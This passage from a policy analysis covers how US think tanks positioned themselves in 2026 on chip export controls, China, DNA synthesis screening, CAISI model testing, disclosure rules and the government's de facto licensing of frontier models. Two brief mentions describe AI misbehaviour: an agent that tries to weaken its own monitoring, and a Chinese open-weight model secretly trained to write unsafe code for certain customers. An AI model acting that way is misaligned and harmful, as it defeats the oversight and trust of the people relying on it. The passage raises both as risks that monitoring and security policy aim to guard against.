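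IFP also argues that delay does harm, citing an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. The estimate is a strong argument for medical research, but it doesn't measure the harm from a slower AI industry. IFP itself attributes the wait for these technologies partly to weak commercial incentives and slow drug approval, and building a 5-gigawatt cluster would not fix either problem.

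The harder problem for IFP is the order of events, which is crucial to its own theory. More computation speeds up both attack and defense. IFP thinks attackers have the advantage in parts of biology because defenses take a long time to deploy, so faster scaling there could make things worse unless defenses get a head start. IFP put spending on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year, less than a six-thousandth of what Carnegie's researchers expect the big companies to spend on clusters. The Launch Sequence aims to narrow that gap, but most of its projects still need funding, while the companies already have theirs.

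## ITIF, AEI and the argument over competing with China

IFP wants AI clusters built in the United States partly because of China, and many arguments against regulating AI rest on the same rivalry. Opponents say that a country that slows its own developers will fall behind one that doesn't. But supporters of export controls also cite China to defend one of the strictest rules in American AI policy, which requires companies to get a license before shipping advanced chips there. An organization's fear of China therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it wants more regulation or less. ITIF and IFP, for example, both take the threat very seriously but disagree sharply about chip exports.

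### ITIF's innovation economics

Robert Atkinson built ITIF around what he calls innovation economics. He thinks long-run growth comes mostly from new technology and higher productivity, while many economists mainly ask how well markets use the resources a country already has. He also thinks markets alone supply too little new technology and productivity growth, because a company that pays for research can't keep all of the benefit. So ITIF has campaigned for more public money for clean-energy technology. Atkinson also co-wrote a 2018 book defending big business, which sets him apart from free-market writers who worry that regulation protects large companies.

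ITIF wants the government to do more than fund research. ITIF's *Hamilton Center on Industrial Strategy* argues that good general conditions for growth are not enough, and that policy must directly help American companies lead in strategically important industries. A libertarian would doubt that officials can identify those industries. ITIF usually answers that China already favors its own industries through what ITIF calls "innovation mercantilism", including the theft of intellectual property and the manipulation of technical standards.

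ITIF measures China's progress with its Hamilton Index, which adds up output in ten advanced industries, including computers and electronics, pharmaceuticals, motor vehicles, machinery, chemicals and basic metals. China's share of world output in these industries rose from 3.5 percent in 1995 to nearly 25 percent, according to ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026). Ostertag (2026) reports in *The Hamilton Index, 2026* that China leads in seven of the ten.

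The index is good evidence of China's strength in manufacturing, but it is weak evidence about AI. Its figures end in 2022, about when ChatGPT came out, and its total includes steel as well as servers. The picture is nearly the opposite for AI computing power. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites Stanford's AI Index, in which chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. That figure counts chips by the company that sells them, so an Nvidia chip running in Shanghai counts as American. Even so, China's position in AI chips is clearly far weaker than its position in cars or chemicals.

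### AEI's individual scholars

AEI takes no institutional positions, so an article on its website gives its author's view. Several of its AI writers favor free markets. Will Rinehart estimates what AI laws cost, and James Pethokoukis opposes making developers ask for permission. An AEI post in 2025 supported the moratorium on state AI laws, but a year later Mark Jamison and his co-author wrote that most of what the states were doing was practical problem-solving.

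AEI also has a large foreign-policy staff, who tend to start from China rather than regulation. Derek Scissors has long argued for tighter limits on American money and technology going to China. Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, has been a nonresident fellow. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two chambers' versions of the annual defense bill, to which Congress may attach new chip controls. Legislators on either side of the chip dispute can therefore probably find support at AEI.

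### Would regulation cost the United States its lead?

The argument that AI laws will help China holds only if the American lead is small enough to lose, the laws slow American developers noticeably, and Chinese developers are free of comparable rules. Castro used the argument against the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence. It is strongest there because the ban would stop American development entirely without stopping China's.

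The American lead is small. In the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), Mark Dalton writes that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, performed within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That is only one measure, and the gap may be wider on harder work. American companies have also released stronger models since, but in late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still only months behind.

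The second claim is much weaker. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and there is no good evidence that it delayed any of the models American companies released during the year. Even by Rinehart's highest estimate, the paperwork for New York's RAISE Act would take ten people about seven weeks, and they could do most of it while engineers finished the model.

The clearest delay came from the federal government. On June 12 the Commerce Department shut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of worries about hacking, and Zhipu released GLM 5.2 a day later. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (October 2026). If the American lead over China is six months, those 19 days used up about a tenth of it. A licensing regime that took three months to approve each model would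 use up half, while a duty to publish a safety framework might use up none. Competition with China is therefore a serious reason to oppose licensing but a weak reason to oppose disclosure rules.

China also regulates AI, contrary to the idea that the United States faces a rival with no AI rules. Since August 2023, most companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. They must also keep a chatbot's answers within the Communist Party's political limits. These requirements look more like licensing than anything California has passed. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. China's rules probably do little to slow the training of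 new models, because the 2023 measures exempt research that the public can't use.

### What the government controls, and how

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need an export license. For AI chips it relies heavily on a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

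Since October 2023, US export rules have generally required a license to sell China chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H20, which the company weakened for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 2,368. The H200 performs about 990 trillion and scores roughly 15,800. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also considers memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

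The effect of a license requirement depends on how the bureau reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses an application unless the company gives an unusually good reason, while under case-by-case review it might approve most applications. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need licenses for many more goods. Another rule extends American controls to some products made abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's chips.

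US policy on chip exports has changed often. The Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips and the tools for making them in October 2022. In January 2025 it added a cap on how many chips most countries could buy, which the Trump administration withdrew. *Regulations and Implications of Selling NVIDIA's H200 Chips* recounts that Trump banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again four months later in return for a 15 percent fee, but that the Chinese government then rejected the chip and told companies to buy from Huawei.

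Export controls are an awkward subject for organizations that oppose licensing AI models, because they also require a company to get permission before it acts and officials to guess at future harm. FAI's leading staff and IFP accept such licensing for chips but oppose it for models. They can defend the difference, since a chip is a physical object from a handful of suppliers and the buyer is a foreign rival. Cato and R Street are more consistent in disliking both, but they have to explain how else to keep the chips from China's military.

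### ITIF's case against the controls

American chip companies sold $77 billion worth of chips to China in 2024, meeting about half of Chinese demand. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that losing all of those sales would cut the companies' research spending by about $14 billion in the first year, since they spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. It also estimates that the industry would support over 80,000 fewer jobs directly and almost 500,000 fewer elsewhere in the economy.

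Those figures are for a complete break with China, which is not current policy. They include memory chips for phones and sensors for cars, which the AI controls mostly leave alone. ITIF also modeled a much milder case, in which the government bars sales to a list of Chinese companies and American firms lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue. That would cost the firms $7.7 billion in revenue and about $1.4 billion in research. This case is closer to the current rules, so quoting $77 billion as the cost of today's controls overstates it tenfold.

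Other research confirms that controls reduce suppliers' sales. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the American companies affected stopped selling to Chinese customers. But the loss is smaller if a company can sell the same product to someone else, a possibility ITIF's model leaves out. Nvidia's best chips have been scarce, so a chip that doesn't go to Alibaba may go to an American cloud company at a similar price. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) looks at that problem from the buyer's side and examines whether H200 production for China would reduce the supply for Americans.

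Castro's stronger argument is that the controls create competitors. Castro writes that five years ago Chinese developers overwhelmingly bought Nvidia's chips and built their software around CUDA, its programming platform. When they became unsure they could keep buying the chips, they began paying Huawei to improve its own and writing software to run on them. ITIF (2025) traces the result in Huawei's Ascend 910 chip, which TSMC made in Taiwan in 2019. After the United States imposed restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 had a slightly better version. Analysts expected the chip's successors to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

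Chinese buyers have turned to domestic suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds the shift clearest in older, simpler chips, where China now has about half of the world's capacity. But CSIS says that capacity began growing rapidly in 2014, eight years before the AI controls, and much of the growth would therefore have happened without them.

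ITIF's own model also fits the argument poorly. It assigns Chinese firms only $9 billion of the $77 billion in sales that American companies would lose, and far more to South Korean, European and Taiwanese firms. ITIF divided the lost sales according to each country's existing market share, which ignores any special effort by Beijing. The model may therefore understate Chinese substitution, but it also can't be used as evidence that such substitution would happen.

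Castro also reports that Chinese agencies and industry groups have opposed going back to American suppliers even when Washington eased the rules. This supports his view that the controls pushed China toward self-sufficiency, but it weakens his case for selling more chips. If Beijing now wants independence whatever the United States does, more sales won't win the customers back. Mowshowitz argues similarly in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* that China will create demand for Huawei's chips in any case, so American sales would hardly slow Huawei down.

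### The case that chips are China's main constraint

Analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP) start from how few advanced chips China can make. They compare the AI computing power that the United States and China would each gain in 2026 under different export policies. In October 2025 they studied the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips intended for China. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes that the B30A would give half the performance of the top model at half the price, so a buyer could order twice as many. Karen Freifeld reported the results of IFP's nine scenarios. If the United States exported no powerful chips, it would gain 30 times as much computing power as China. In the median scenario, with a small number of sales, it would gain four times as much, and in the worst scenario China would gain more.

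The advantage falls so fast because China starts with so little. Suppose American buyers get 30 units of new computing power and China gets 1. If the United States diverts 5 of those 30 units to China, American buyers still have 25, a sixth less than before, but China has 6, six times as much. A lead of 30 to 1 shrinks to about 4 to 1.

The Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200 that December in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It estimated that the American advantage would be between 21 and 49 to one with no exports or smuggling, and between 1.2 and 6.7 to one with unrestricted H200 sales. The second range is wide because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would buy.

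Chinese sources support the basic claim. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds open admissions of a gap in high-end computing in authoritative Chinese commentary. David Feith writes in a Hudson Institute paper that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. These companies have some reason to complain, since they want to buy the chips, but they have no wish to help American supporters of the controls, whose case the complaint strengthens.

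IFP's case is weakest where it links computing power to results. If a huge American advantage in chips leaves Chinese models only months behind, then either computing power matters less than IFP thinks or Chinese developers are making up for the shortage in other ways. There is good evidence that they are. Some rent American chips in data centers abroad, some use smuggled chips, and some train models on the outputs of American models. A developer can also match last year's best model for much less than it cost to build. But a country short of chips will struggle to serve hundreds of millions of users or run large numbers of AI agents, and rankings of individual models don't show that.

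Castro says China has an enormous amount of computing power, much of it unused. Most of the idle machines are probably old, badly located or hard to program; otherwise, his claim would be hard to reconcile with the complaints from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

ITIF and IFP are partly arguing about different periods. Controls can hold China back for the next few years but leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten years. Someone who expects AI to transform military power before 2030 should care most about the next few years, while someone who expects a long commercial contest has more reason to worry about Huawei.

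### The H200 decision

Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A to China in November 2025, but in December he said the United States would permit sales of the H200. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. IFP estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. Carnegie Endowment researchers had argued a month earlier that the number of chips sold mattered most, because a few hundred thousand would affect the US-China balance far less than several million. They cited IFP's estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year without a limit.

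In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the approvals. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the department had approved 879,868 of the chips by May 11, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, although the Pentagon has linked all three to the Chinese military.

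Feith estimates that Huawei's entire output for 2026 will equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. An H200 does roughly two-fifths as much 16-bit arithmetic as a B300, so the approved chips would equal about 350,000 B300s, more than twice Feith's highest figure for Huawei. That supports IFP's view that export decisions matter more than anything Huawei can do this year.

Despite the approvals, Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that they had stopped. The decision therefore brought less revenue to Nvidia and less benefit to China than its supporters and critics had expected. The approvals still showed how quickly one official could change the balance, and many members of Congress now want to take that decision away from the department.

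### Chip bills in Congress

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried first with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The bill suited a time of shortage because it presented export controls as help for American start-ups. Nvidia lobbied against the bill with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defense bill.

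A year later the politics had changed, and the government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. In mid-November 2026 the administration moved to block China's remote access to the latest chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed. On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

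The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the new chip restrictions the same day (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not passed the defense bill by December 5.

| Bill | Main provisions | Position in early December 2026 |
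|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get first call on advanced chips | Left out of the 2025 defense bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote access; 30 days for Congress to block other licenses | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Same |
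| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools; allies get 150 days to match them | Same |

The AI Overwatch Act goes most directly against ITIF's advice. Its 18-month ban would give Chinese companies another reason to distrust American suppliers, since the rules could change again in 2028. The Chip Security Act should be easier for both sides to accept because it wouldn't ban any legal sales, and better tracking would make it safer to sell to countries such as Singapore. Nvidia has already said it will require some cloud customers abroad to install software that can track its chips.

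The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, especially those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Current rules restrict many of the most important tools only for certain Chinese chipmakers, so other Chinese companies can still buy them. FAI's Samuel Hammond and Daniel King support the bill. Castro's warnings about Huawei are, unexpectedly, also an argument for it, because if the danger is that China will replace American chips with its own, the obvious response is to deny it the tools to make them.

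The costs would fall largely on allies. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and negotiators have already softened the bill to let the company seek permission to service restricted machines there. Making foreign toolmakers follow similar rules would partly answer Dean Ball's complaint that existing tool controls do little to slow China, because Chinese buyers would find it harder to buy from those companies. But China could retaliate, and in July Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

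### Chinese open-weight models

The United States can use export controls to keep chips out of China, but it has no similar way to keep out Chinese models such as GLM 5.2, which anyone can download and run. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

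Dalton had defended openness for R Street that July. He argues that whether to publish a model is a decision about engineering and distribution, not national loyalty. American software became strong through shared code such as Linux, which runs more than 96 percent of the million busiest web servers, because outsiders could find the flaws and build on what worked. He accepts that open-weight models carry risks, but he questions whether restricting one company's model controls a dangerous ability or only determines who can use it easily. He writes that similar abilities appeared elsewhere within weeks of Anthropic limiting access to Mythos.

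The comparison with Linux works for adoption but less well for security. A programmer can read Linux's code line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. If a developer trained a model to write subtly unsafe code for certain customers, outside experts might not find it. However, an American company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send data to China, which removes one of the most common worries about Chinese technology.

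Banning Chinese models only in federal contracts and critical infrastructure seems reasonable, because a hidden flaw would do the most damage there. There is much less reason to stop a travel company from using one to answer customers' questions.

Dalton and the House chairs both want stronger American open models, but removing restrictions would not be enough to produce them. No state forbids companies from publishing their models' weights, and the leading American developers keep their best models closed mainly because they make money selling access. Chinese developers have more reason to give theirs away, because a company short of chips gains users who run its models on their own machines. American companies would need a different incentive, and ITIF's innovation economics suggests that public money could provide one. Free-market groups would find that harder to support than Dalton's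 defense of openness.

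## Where they agree with AI safety organizations

IFP and some of FAI's staff support chip export controls, as do many AI safety groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI. Some of the eight organizations also agree with these groups about synthetic DNA, federal testing, disclosure, whistleblowers and giving defenders early access to models that are good at hacking. They agree much less about whether government should be able to stop a model's release, as the Trump administration did in June 2026.

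### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist can design a piece of DNA on a computer and order it online from a company that makes and ships it. In 2002 microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus from scratch. The same genetic material would cost less than $1,000 today, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Its researchers also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a coworking space without being asked any questions.

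A synthetic DNA company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. If the company also keeps records, investigators can trace an order later. Many of the largest sellers already do this voluntarily. There is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA.

On June 4, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and IFP published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, asking Congress to require both. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did executives of synthetic DNA companies. Other signers included Alex Tabarrok of Mercatus, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Sayash Kapoor, who is known for his skepticism about claims made for AI. They could all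 sign partly because the letter did not require them to agree about AI. The signers called the evidence on today's threat "genuinely mixed" but noted that AI systems now beat PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields.

The supporters' reasons differ. ARI endorsed the main Senate bill because AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain, Rocco explains in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. AEI's Franz (2026) makes more of a business case in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. She argues that companies that screen bear costs that careless competitors avoid, so a rule for everyone who sells to Americans, including Chinese companies, would protect the responsible ones. Senator Cotton's office lists three large DNA companies among the bill's supporters, which fits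 her argument. IFP mainly wants to gain time, because vaccines and other defenses will take years to reach everyone.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026), which would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to buyers in the United States. Sellers would have to check sequences and customers. They would also share information about suspicious orders, to catch buyers who split a dangerous sequence among several companies. Auditors would test sellers at random intervals, for instance by placing fake orders. A court could order an individual who broke the rules to pay up to $500,000, and a company up to $750,000.

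The bill would limit the burden by exempting clearly harmless sequences from customer checks and letting sellers approve established universities faster. The checks are also getting cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer screening cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer.

IFP thinks screening achieves little until more than half of all suppliers do it, and aims for 80 percent. If screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has an 18 percent chance of getting caught when 20 percent of suppliers screen, and a 72 percent chance when 80 percent do. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can go to one of them, so IFP warns against publishing a list of those that do.

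The White House has since adopted a policy that may run into this problem. On November 5 it issued rules requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The rules take full effect in October 2027 and don't cover privately funded laboratories. Researchers will need a way to find out which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could probably use the same information to find out which aren't. A law covering every seller would reduce this risk, but only in the American market. By IFP's count, the United States, China and the European Union together have about 70 percent of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, so even mandates in all three would fall short of its goal without some voluntary screening elsewhere.

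FAI's Josh Wentzel told Fortune (2026) that mandatory screening was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Within the free-market camp, that description is nearly true. No one from Cato, R Street, ITIF or the Abundance Institute signed the letter, but that doesn't show that they oppose screening. A strict libertarian could object to making small biotech companies pay for checks before they have hurt anyone. However, Adam Thierer's exception for catastrophic and irreversible harms would seem to cover a pandemic, and the rule applies to a few hundred suppliers, not to everyone who builds an AI model. The letter also encourages states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines, which is something free-market groups rarely do.

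### Money and legal authority for CAISI

CAISI gets access to models before release under its agreements with developers, and tests whether the models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in 2026, which brought the total to five.

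ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI all support the bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell that would write CAISI into law. In statements published by Senator Young's office (2026), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation praised the bill's voluntary standards and support for research. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said American leadership "means nothing" if people can't trust the models. A software trade association added that CAISI's British counterpart has ten times the staff and funding.

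These supporters disagree about whether CAISI should lead to more AI laws. Steinhauser asked Congress to follow the bill with laws on AI's effects on workers and families, while many free-market supporters hope a competent testing agency will make further laws unnecessary. They can work together on CAISI's budget for now, but if its tests find something alarming, supporters like Steinhauser will probably ask for new powers and the free-market supporters will probably say the system is working.

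R Street's Thierer, FAI's Daniel King and IFP have all favored giving CAISI more resources. Free-market groups are warier of making its tests compulsory. The James Madison Institute, which is not one of the eight, fears that officials could hold up a model until its developer made political concessions, such as changing how the model answers questions about federal policy. The fear is reasonable given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. According to Transformer, OpenAI has proposed a compromise in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not approve or block them.

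Tests before release can also come too late. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew it existed. A model that a company uses only internally could still be stolen or misbehave, and an agreement about releases might not cover it.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

AI safety groups see disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 as a minimum. For people who distrust regulators, these laws have the advantage that no official has to decide whether a model is safe. Dean Ball included disclosure requirements in his draft statute.

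The two sides have argued less about disclosure than about what states should give up in exchange for it, as the safety groups' opposition to the Great American AI Act showed. R Street wants Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models, even through disclosure laws, and AEI's Will Rinehart criticized New York's law when it still required outside audits. Ball is therefore closer to the safety groups on the duty to disclose than some of his free-market allies are.

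According to FAI, its staff members Blaine Dillingham, King and Soham Mehta also proposed to CAISI a technical system for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers could use it to monitor agents while they run, intervene when necessary and report incidents. It would be more useful than a yearly safety framework for catching an agent that tries to weaken its own monitoring.

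Whistleblower protection makes disclosure more reliable. Developers write their own safety reports, and often only their employees know what a report leaves out. A whistleblower law bars a company from firing or otherwise punishing an employee who reports a danger. The Great American AI Act and the Illinois audit law include such protections, according to Mintz.

Ball called for whistleblower protection in a 2024 article for Time with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had become one of the company's best-known critics. The policy fits Ball's views because it needs no new agency or safety standard and places little burden on a company with nothing to hide. The hardest part is defining which dangers the protection covers. A narrow definition leaves out warnings about problems nobody foresaw, while a broad one could protect an employee who reveals trade secrets over an ordinary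 disagreement. The other seven organizations have said much less about whistleblower protection than about preemption or licensing.

### Early access for defenders

Under early access, a developer whose model is good at finding software flaws first gives it to software companies, banks and others who can fix the flaws, and releases it more widely later. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and by early June 2026 it was extending access to organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Transformer.

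King argued for an "AI fast-lane" for American defenders, and he, Dillingham and Mehta asked CAISI to create a standard framework for deciding who gets advanced hacking abilities. IFP argues for developing defensive technologies first, which leads to a similar policy. AI safety groups can support this policy because it reduces the danger without relying on every user to behave well, and FAI can support it as a way to strengthen national security without banning anything.

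R Street's Ed Tarnowski dissents most clearly, because he thinks restricted access leaves out too many defenders. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may badly need a model and never be given access. This objection is stronger when the head start is long. A few weeks might be enough to fix the worst flaws in major products, but a year would leave everyone outside the program with weaker tools than those inside it.

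### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order combining early access with federal testing on June 2, 2026, a week after pulling it at the last minute. Transformer reported that White House adviser David Sacks had led the effort to stop it, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials revived it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model and that some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14. The final order allows up to 30 days.

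*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Those 30 days come before most defenders get the model, and the order doesn't specify how much longer the public should wait. It also sets no test for biological risks and gives no named role to CAISI, the agency that both camps want to fund.

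The Foundation for American Innovation says the order reflects Ball's case for voluntary testing, but Ball disagreed. He told his followers that he was "fairly confident this is a mistake" and that the administration was preparing the infrastructure for a licensing regime. He called it "egregious" that officials would classify how the supposedly voluntary system worked. His criticism was consistent with his earlier support for open agreements between developers and a civilian agency, since the order gave the main decision to an intelligence agency working in secret.

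The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit. Just Security argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. But the disclaimer doesn't stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

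### How the government withdrew two models

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, even if that person is in the United States. A company can't easily check the citizenship of millions of users, so a ban on foreign users works much like a ban on release. Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1.

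At first it was unclear whether officials had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought they had not, because two weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had to wait for approval. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would first release the model only to partners the government had vetted, and said this should not become the normal process.

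The same day, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Some critics take the risks very seriously, including Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, he called the approval process an "almost vibes-based system" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they now needed. That is a good argument for funding CAISI, whether or not one supports licensing.

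The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) also called the framework licensing in practice. He noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, or whether a participating developer could share a model with other governments.

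"Licensing" seems a fair description of what the largest companies face with their most capable models. No law requires OpenAI to ask permission before it releases a model, but it would be reckless not to after what happened to Anthropic. It is unclear whether the description fits smaller developers, because the rules are secret. In one respect this arrangement is worse for companies than an ordinary licensing law, which would have published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal.

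R Street's Tarnowski and Mark Dalton objected to the restrictions more than to the testing. After the midterms, Cato's Londono argued for a modest law that could survive a presidential veto. The events of June weaken his hope that the veto will keep regulation light, because a veto can't protect developers from an administration that restricts models without legislation.

AI safety advocates were more willing to accept the order. Kasten called the 30-day review a "reasonable compromise", though he wanted the government to know more about models that companies use internally. People who think a release could cause a disaster will tolerate some arbitrary decisions to prevent one, while Ball and R Street think those decisions are the larger danger.

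### Which organizations support which policies

The table covers public positions through early December 2026. A name in parentheses means the entry is based on one person's view. This matters most for AEI and FAI because their scholars often speak only for themselves.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Divided or conditional | No position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory DNA screening | FAI, IFP, AEI (Franz), Mercatus (Tabarrok) | None | None | Abundance, Cato, ITIF, R Street |
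| More support for CAISI's voluntary tests | FAI, IFP, ITIF, R Street | None | None | Abundance, AEI, Cato, Mercatus |
| Disclosure by frontier developers | FAI (Ball) | AEI (Rinehart, on New York's 2025 bill) | R Street, which opposes state laws | Abundance, Cato, IFP, ITIF, Mercatus |
| Whistleblower protection | FAI (Ball) | None | None | All others |
| Early access for defenders | FAI, IFP | None | R Street, which opposes keeping models from others | Abundance, AEI, Cato, ITIF, Mercatus |
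| Government approval before release | None | Abundance, Cato, FAI (Ball), IFP, ITIF, R Street, AEI (Pethokoukis) | None | Mercatus |
| New liability for users' misuse | None | Abundance, ITIF, R Street, Mercatus (Ball, in 2024) | None | AEI, Cato, FAI, IFP |
| A pause or ban on frontier development | None | ITIF, R Street, FAI (Dillingham) | None | Abundance, AEI, Cato, IFP, Mercatus |

Agreement is strongest where the danger is specific and someone can test whether a policy works. An auditor can order a dangerous DNA sequence and see whether the supplier ships it, and CAISI can measure whether a model finds a known software flaw. Neither test requires an official to weigh a model's overall benefits against its overall risks, as approval powers would. Some kinds of liability also require that judgment, because a court has to decide after a disaster what a careful developer would have done.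 A pause is broader still, since it stops harmless research as well as dangerous research.

A less flattering explanation is that these organizations agree to whatever the industry accepts. DNA companies asked for mandatory screening, and all five leading AI labs signed agreements with CAISI, while companies generally dislike liability and delay. Industry acceptance probably explains part of the pattern, since a policy that no company opposes is easy to endorse. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI was willing to accept mandatory tests while Ball and other free-market writers preferred voluntary ones. If Congress takes up OpenAI's proposal, the eight organizations will have to decide whether they object to mandatory testing itself or only to letting officials act on the results.

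## Funding and evidence of influence since 2024

If these organizations tend to endorse what AI companies accept, one possible reason is that AI companies provide some of their funding. The amount varies widely. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) gets almost a third of its income from industry and venture capital, ITIF's published donors are mostly companies, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) takes no corporate money.

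### FAI's growth in 2025

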